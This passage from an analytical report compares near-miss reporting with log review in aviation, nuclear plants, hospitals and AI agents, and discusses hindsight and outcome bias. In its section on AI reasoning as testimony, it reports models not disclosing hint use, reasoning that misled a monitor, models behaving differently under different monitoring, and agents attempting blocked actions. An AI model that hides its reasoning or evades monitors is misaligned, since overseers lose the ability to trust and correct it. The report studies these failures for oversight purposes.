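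Supporters of a broad duty reply that harms which look insignificant one by one can be severe in total. Monthly counts of rejected actions by type, submitted with the number of tasks, could also help find such harms. Companies could then describe individually only those events in which a single safeguard prevented the agent from causing serious harm. The blocked command would qualify, since only the permission check protected the hospital's supply. Companies would still have to judge how many safeguards remained, and they might be too optimistic.

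Fear of liability is harder to address, because a report that an agent nearly cut off a hospital could become evidence against the developer after a later accident. Ezell and colleagues note that the law on sharing such information is unclear, which discourages full reports. A National Law Review article by a lawyer whose firm advises companies recommends that counsel direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. The lawyer also expects the agencies' voluntary practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A company that shares nothing may therefore face some legal risk too.

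The anonymity and protection from penalties that encourage pilots to report would work less well for AI developers. So few companies make the most capable models that a description of the event might identify the company involved. Immunity would also be worth much more to a company than to a pilot, and a developer could report a dangerous fault mainly to escape the consequences of leaving it in place. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but allow claimants to prove the same facts from the logs.

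Employees need protection as well, because a company can report only what its staff are willing to tell it. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Four clearly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle, two were vague and five did not mention one. Some of these companies may have unpublished procedures.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to an authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others so that all of them can learn. Near misses fit better under information sharing. Voluntary reporting may produce franker accounts, since people who choose to write have something they want others to know, but some pilots' voluntary reports are too terse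 to be useful.

Voluntary reports are also hard to compare if each company describes events in its own terms. An article in Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record covering the agent's assignment and tools, the action it attempted, the evidence, how staff detected and contained the event, its effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. Regulators and affected parties would get the full technical version, and the public would get a summary without details that could help an attacker. Smaller developers might struggle with the cost of careful reporting, so the article suggests common templates and shared testing facilities.

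The law could require reports of a short list of serious near misses and leave the rest to a voluntary scheme. US air traffic controllers already have both mandatory and voluntary reporting programmes. According to The Vanguard USA, Congress is considering a bill that would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, but the bill concerns incidents rather than near misses.

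A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for events. If the deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an event, a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Nuclear operators have less opportunity to do this because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant. The US practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and having independent auditors assess whether the monitoring works. An auditor could also test the monitoring by sending a forbidden command and seeing whether anyone at the company notices.

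## The two methods compared: coverage, delay, causes and bias

A law can require a company to keep a log, but someone still has to recognise the danger it records. The table compares how long this took in the main cases. The last column shows what people's reports added where records revealed the event, and what later analysis added where a person noticed it first.

| Case | What recorded the event | Who recognised it | Recognition delay | Reporting delay | What the other method added |
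|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United's approach to Dulles, 1974 | Probably the crew's report to the airline | The crew | Probably minutes | More than six weeks to reach investigators | The TWA investigation connected it with a misleading chart |
| Relief valve at Davis-Besse, 1977 | Plant instruments and a written report | The operator | About 25 minutes | 13 days to the written report | Scoring put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000 |
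| Wrong-patient orders in New York, 2010 | The order log | The clinician who cancelled the order | Up to ten minutes | Hours, when researchers phoned | Interviews identified interruptions as the main cause |
| Helicopters near Reagan National, 2021–2024 | Radar and flight recorders | Some pilots and controllers, later the NTSB | Over three years for the oldest encounters in the NTSB's count | At most six weeks to publication | Pilots' reports described many of the causes |
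| Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 | Vehicle logs and bus cameras | Waymo and the Austin school district | One to six weeks for Waymo | Six to ten weeks to the recall | A television report led to the federal inquiry |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Transcripts and server logs | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2½ days, and nine days for OpenAI's role | About three days for Hugging Face, one for OpenAI | Staff alerts had revealed part of the danger in June |
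| Anthropic's incidents from April 2026 | Transcripts | Anthropic's reviewers | 85 to 114 days | Three days to the organisations | Nothing, because nobody had reported them |
| Anthropic's January 2026 incident | Transcripts | Anthropic's staff | Six to eight months | 9 to 39 days | Nothing, because the model's attempts to abort alerted nobody |
| False report about a Chinese ship, 2026 | The report and probably the chatbot's log | Officials who checked it | Probably short | Three to six months, through the press | Nothing public so far |

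People recognised the problem within minutes when they were handling the valve or the order themselves, but it took months when the only trace was a file that nobody had a reason to open. Quick recognition did not always lead to quick reporting. The public did not hear about the ship for months, while Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days of finding incidents that were months old.

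These cases are a poor guide to typical delays because all of them eventually became known. The table cannot include events that nobody has recognised yet, whose delays are still growing.

Sometimes one recognised error leads to a search that uncovers many others. *Detection and Notification*, a textbook chapter on incident reporting, describes a case at a Massachusetts hospital. In February 1999 a urologist asked for a second look at a patient's 1996 biopsy because the patient's illness and a new biopsy did not fit the earlier result. The first reading had been wrong. After finding another misread biopsy from the same period, the hospital reread all 279 prostate biopsies from 1995 to 1997 and found 20 errors. It then faced rereading about 6,000 other biopsies. When it sought help from professional bodies, they routinely asked why it wanted to expose more errors.

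### Estimating what both methods missed

An airline that receives 40 reports of near misses in a year might have had 50 near misses or 5,000, so it cannot calculate from the reports alone what share of them were reported. A log review has the same problem, because it lists only the events it found.

If the airline uses both methods, it can estimate the total from the overlap. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many in a second catch carry the mark. For near misses, the formula is:

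estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ is the number of events in the reports, *n*₂ the number that the log review found, and *m* the number found by both. With 40 reported events, 120 from the logs and 12 in both:

40 × 120 / 12 = 400

The log review found 12 of the 40 reported events, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all near misses, then its 120 events came from a total of 400. By the same reasoning, the reports would cover 10 percent of all near misses (12/120). Together the methods found 148 different events (40 + 120 − 12), which would leave about 252 that neither found.

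The calculation assumes that an event in the reports is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. But both methods tend to pick up conspicuous events more often. A violent swerve, for example, frightens the pilot and exceeds a limit in the flight data. The next table shows the same three totals in a case where the true number of near misses is 1,000.

| Type of near miss | True number | In reports | In log review | In both |
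|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Quiet | 950 | 20 | 95 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 120 | 12 |

Conspicuous events make up 5 percent of the near misses but 10 of the 12 that both methods found. They make each method look more sensitive than it is, so the estimate of 400 is far too low. Applying the formula separately to each type gives the right answer, 50 conspicuous events (20 × 25 / 10) and 950 quiet ones (20 × 95 / 2). But the airline would have to know which events to treat as quiet, and the estimate for quiet events depends on only two matches. A third would reduce it from 950 to 633.

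The estimate can also be too high if the methods favour different events. *Detection and Notification* describes an eight-month study by Jha, Kuperman and colleagues of injuries caused by drugs in nine hospital units. Reviewers who read patients' charts found 398 injuries, a computer monitor that searched for signs such as requests for antidotes found 275, and voluntary reports contained 23. Together, the three methods found 617 separate injuries.

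The three counts add up to 696, 79 more than the 617 injuries found. The overlap between chart review and the monitor must have been between 56 and 79, depending on how many of the 23 reported injuries the other methods also found. The formula then gives a total of roughly 1,400 to 2,000 injuries, two or three times the number found. The true total may be lower, because the small overlap could mean that the monitor and the chart reviewers were good at finding different kinds of injury, rather than that both missed most of them.

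Matching the events can also be difficult. If the airline's analysts miss two of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 480. Confidential schemes make missed matches more likely because they remove details that identify a flight. Tamuz describes a related drawback of anonymity in the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system pools reports nationally, so its analysts can recognise a rare pattern that would look like an isolated event at one airline. But they also remove the airline's name, so nobody can use these reports to find a fault specific to one airline.

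The formula is of little use for AI agents if no agent or employee reports anything at the time, because *n*₁ and *m* are then both zero. Two log searches could replace the two methods, but they would have to look for different signs. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its wider search found the same three plus the one from January. The formula gives a total of four (3 × 4 / 3), which suggests that all have been found, but both searches looked for signs of internet access and could easily have missed the same events.

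An auditor can measure sensitivity more directly by planting events. If the auditor sends 20 forbidden commands and the company's monitors detect 15, the monitors' sensitivity to such commands is 75 percent. The test does not measure sensitivity to dangers the auditor did not think to imitate.

Both methods are likely to miss some failures. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many consequential AI failures look so much like ordinary operation that users and organisations can overlook them. Their article is a perspective piece without new data, but the false report about the ship's cargo fits the description. They also warn that relying on AI can weaken people's ability to notice mistakes. If so, the number of reports could fall while the number of errors rises.

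Self-reports can also be compared with reports from trained observers. *Detection and Notification* quotes a report on British anaesthetists in which self-reporting captured only about 30 percent of the incidents that independent observers reported. But observers are expensive, people may work differently when watched, and a rare event may not happen for months.

### What witnesses and logs reveal about causes

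A witness can explain what somebody intended, misunderstood or worked around. Tamuz quotes a pilot's report from a NASA newsletter: "As I was accelerating down the runway, a shadow appeared." Another aircraft was landing directly in front. Radar data might give the distance between the two aircraft, but only the pilot could report that the first warning was a shadow.

Logs are better than witness reports for establishing the order and timing of events. A frightened witness may put events in the wrong order or misjudge how long they took. A flight recorder records altitude throughout the flight, and a hospital's computer records how long a doctor took to cancel an order. Logs also cover people who noticed nothing, such as helicopter pilots who never heard the alarms in other cockpits.

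*Detection and Notification* points out that radar data would not reveal an error of intention, or a lapse that someone corrected before the aircraft came too close. Suppose a controller means to clear one aircraft to descend, addresses the wrong one and corrects himself two seconds later. Neither aircraft has begun to descend by then, so the radar tracks look normal. The radio recording contains both messages but doesn't show why he confused the two aircraft.

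Fear of punishment can make witnesses less frank. Cohen, quoted in the chapter, criticises mandatory reporting schemes in US hospitals for using the information mainly to punish. According to the chapter, his objections mostly concern how officials have used such schemes, not the duty to report itself.

An explanation also has to reach someone who can use it. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who phoned doctors about prescribing errors and recorded the ones they prevented this way. The pharmacy did not share these records with the doctors or their trainers, so the doctors could not learn from the pattern of their errors.

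### How memory changes with delay

Witnesses' memories become less accurate over time, but their confidence may not fall as much. In *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, Talarico and Rubin (2003) asked 54 students on 12 September 2001 to describe how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks and to describe a recent everyday event. When the students described both again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later, their accounts had become less consistent with the originals to a similar degree, but they had lost confidence only in the everyday memory. A pilot's vivid and confident account of a near collision may therefore be no more accurate than a hesitant account of a routine flight.

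Learning the outcome can also change what people remember having believed. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprint of a 1975 article) describes an earlier study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the visits, people estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they tried to recall their estimates. The estimates they recalled tended to be too high for events they believed had happened and too low for events they believed had not.

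An employee interviewed after an accident may similarly remember being more worried than she was. Even a short note written on the day would be better evidence of what she thought. Interviewers can reduce both problems by calling early, as the New York hospital researchers did.

### An AI's written reasoning as testimony

An AI agent's written reasoning does not fade as a person's memory does. The model writes it during the event, before anyone knows the outcome, so in this respect it is more like a report made at the time than a later interview. The main question is whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the action.

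*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. An investigator who assumed that an unmentioned hint had no influence would have been wrong in most of these cases.

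These models are old for 2026, and a short test question is unlike a task that takes an agent many hours. An agent may need to write down more of a long plan to carry it out, so its reasoning could be more informative about the plan, though not necessarily about why the agent chose it.

In Anthropic's own incidents, a model's written reasoning misled a monitor in one run and was the only thing that alerted the monitor in another. An investigator should therefore usually give more weight to reasoning that reveals a plan to break a rule than to reasoning that excuses the action. For example, "this target is probably simulated" is an excuse for continuing the task. The absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that there was no plan, because training can teach models to hide one.

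Researchers can test an AI's explanation of an event by changing one fact and running the event again, as Anthropic did, but they cannot do this with a pilot. These reruns are better evidence of what influenced the model than its own explanation, if the developer has kept the same version of the model and enough of the environment it ran in.

Questioning the model afterwards is less reliable, because in Anthropic's experiments the answers depended on how the questions were worded and on the supposed audience. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly warn that a model that complies under one kind of monitoring may not comply under another.

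### Hindsight

Fischhoff's three experiments tested how knowing an outcome affects how people judge the events before it. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read no ending, and the others read one of four possible outcomes stated as fact, whether or not it was true. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes.

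Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Fischhoff repeated the test with four events and several groups of students, making 24 comparisons. In every one, students rated the outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

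The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read no ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the British won rated it at 5.78. An investigator choosing log entries for a timeline could make the same mistake, because an alert that seemed minor at the time looks important after a break-in.

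In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had read no ending. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome. Someone judging what OpenAI's staff should have understood on 27 June is in a similar position to the students in the third experiment who had read an ending.

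Fischhoff accepts that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. If similar wars had usually ended in Gurkha victories, for example, another Gurkha victory would be a reason to raise the estimate. But the last two experiments asked people what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, so this defence does not apply to those experiments.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021. With 890 participants, they found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. FORRT also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. These failures make the size of the effect less certain, and it may depend on the materials or the people tested.

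Hindsight bias mainly affects retrospective reconstruction, especially after an accident. A report written at the time is less vulnerable because its author describes the danger before learning what followed. It loses some of this protection when a reviewer who knows the outcome reads it months later.

### Judging identical care by its result

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthesiologists for outcome bias. They took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury, and wrote a second version of each that changed only the outcome, from temporary to permanent injury or the reverse. The doctors, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

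In 15 of the 21 pairs, doctors rated the care more harshly when the outcome was more severe. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Some of the change could have come from doctors who chose "impossible to judge", so the share who judged the care inappropriate may have risen by less than 31 points.

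People may show outcome bias even when they disapprove of it. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants all the relevant information that a decision maker had, then told them how the decision turned out. Participants rated the thinking behind the decision as better when the result was good. Those who were asked felt that they should not consider the outcome, but they did so anyway.

The bias varies in strength. In a survey about malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome had little effect on whether primary care doctors thought the patient needed a specialist, but changing how the illness had first appeared had a large effect. The doctors may have found it easier to concentrate on the medical facts because the question was more specific than whether care was appropriate.

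Outcome bias can distort reviews under both methods. Someone reconstructing an accident may condemn a decision that was reasonable at the time, and someone reviewing a near-miss report may excuse a reckless decision because it ended well. A clinic that acts only on cases with serious injuries will miss poor care that, by luck, did no harm.

### Near misses taken as proof of safety

People may not report a near miss at all if they mistake it for a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings after the near miss and the success, and significantly different ones after the failure. They apparently treated an escape that depended on chance as evidence of good management.

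In a second set of studies, people who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people without it. In one of these experiments, both groups received the same failure data, and their information differed only by a single paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near-miss information lowered how much risk people felt, but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure.

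A safe ending can justify some reduction in the estimate, though usually a small one. Suppose an engineer thinks a manoeuvre fails either 10 percent or 30 percent of the time, and considers both equally likely. Her overall estimate is 20 percent. One safe attempt makes the lower rate somewhat more likely:

P(10% rate | safe attempt) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.5625

new estimate = (0.5625 × 10%) + (0.4375 × 30%) = 18.75%

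The estimate falls by just over one percentage point. If she also learns that the attempt succeeded only because the wind changed, the near miss may be a reason to raise the estimate.

This bias mainly threatens reporting at the time, because people rarely report what they regard as a success. It can also mislead someone who reads the logs afterwards, because thousands of harmless encounters between aircraft can look like proof that the route is safe.

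Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more cautious when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy for hindsight and outcome bias is to keep reviewers unaware of the outcome. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends this for diagnostic errors, along with a structured assessment of the care by an independent panel. According to the site, radiologists interpret a chest X-ray differently if they know what happened to the patient, so hindsight can affect how reviewers read even a fixed record.

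The experiments support withholding the outcome from reviewers rather than telling them to disregard it. In Fischhoff's experiment, telling people to ignore the outcome reduced the effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. In Caplan and colleagues' study, a reviewer who had seen neither outcome could not have been influenced by one.

If the person preparing the file knows the outcome, they may include only the log entries that now seem relevant. It is safer to set a cut-off time and give reviewers everything that staff could see before it, including false alarms. For the alert of 27 June, that would mean the full queue the on-call staff had in front of them. The outcome of a famous accident cannot be hidden from reviewers, and even for an obscure event, a reviewer may guess from the fact that there is a review that something went wrong.

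Mixing in uneventful cases makes that guess less useful and gives investigators something to compare the accident with. Tamuz observes that after a single accident it can be hard to tell a precursor from a coincidence. Suppose staff ignored the same kind of alert before each of four break-ins. If they had also ignored 396 similar alerts without harm, 1 percent of ignored alerts preceded a break-in. If they had ignored only four harmless ones, the share would be 50 percent. The company might decide to pause its tests in either case, but it would judge the staff differently.

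This argument for reviewing uneventful cases is based on arithmetic, not on a trial that measured reviewers' bias. Hospitals that draw patient records at random already make a comparison with uneventful cases possible, and the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in also sampled messages at random. When a danger is rare, random samples can only supplement a targeted search.

Setting thresholds in advance can help organisations review near misses that people regard as successes. If an airline decides in January that any encounter within 500 feet needs review, a crew in June cannot cite the safe landing of both aircraft as a reason to dismiss one. Most of the evidence comes from practice. Nuclear analysts score failures against a published threshold even when nobody was hurt, whereas FAA reviewers without a common definition of a close encounter dismissed all 874 alerts near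 Reagan National. These organisations differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the threshold.

A threshold can also be badly placed, like the height below which cockpit systems stop telling pilots to climb or descend. Organisations therefore need to revise their thresholds, but they should record when and why. Otherwise a manager could remove an embarrassing event from the count by moving the threshold afterwards.

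Staff can also write down their reasons and expectations when they decide to continue. The study of Nixon's visits supports this, because people misremembered their own predictions within months. A note such as "probably harmless, stop if it reaches a second server" would show reviewers what staff believed and what limit they had set before anyone knew the outcome.

Managers can influence whether people recognise a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and a project's importance. The study was observational, so other differences between projects may have contributed. In experiments, short messages about accountability or a project's importance led business students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically, which provides some support for the idea that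 managers have an influence.
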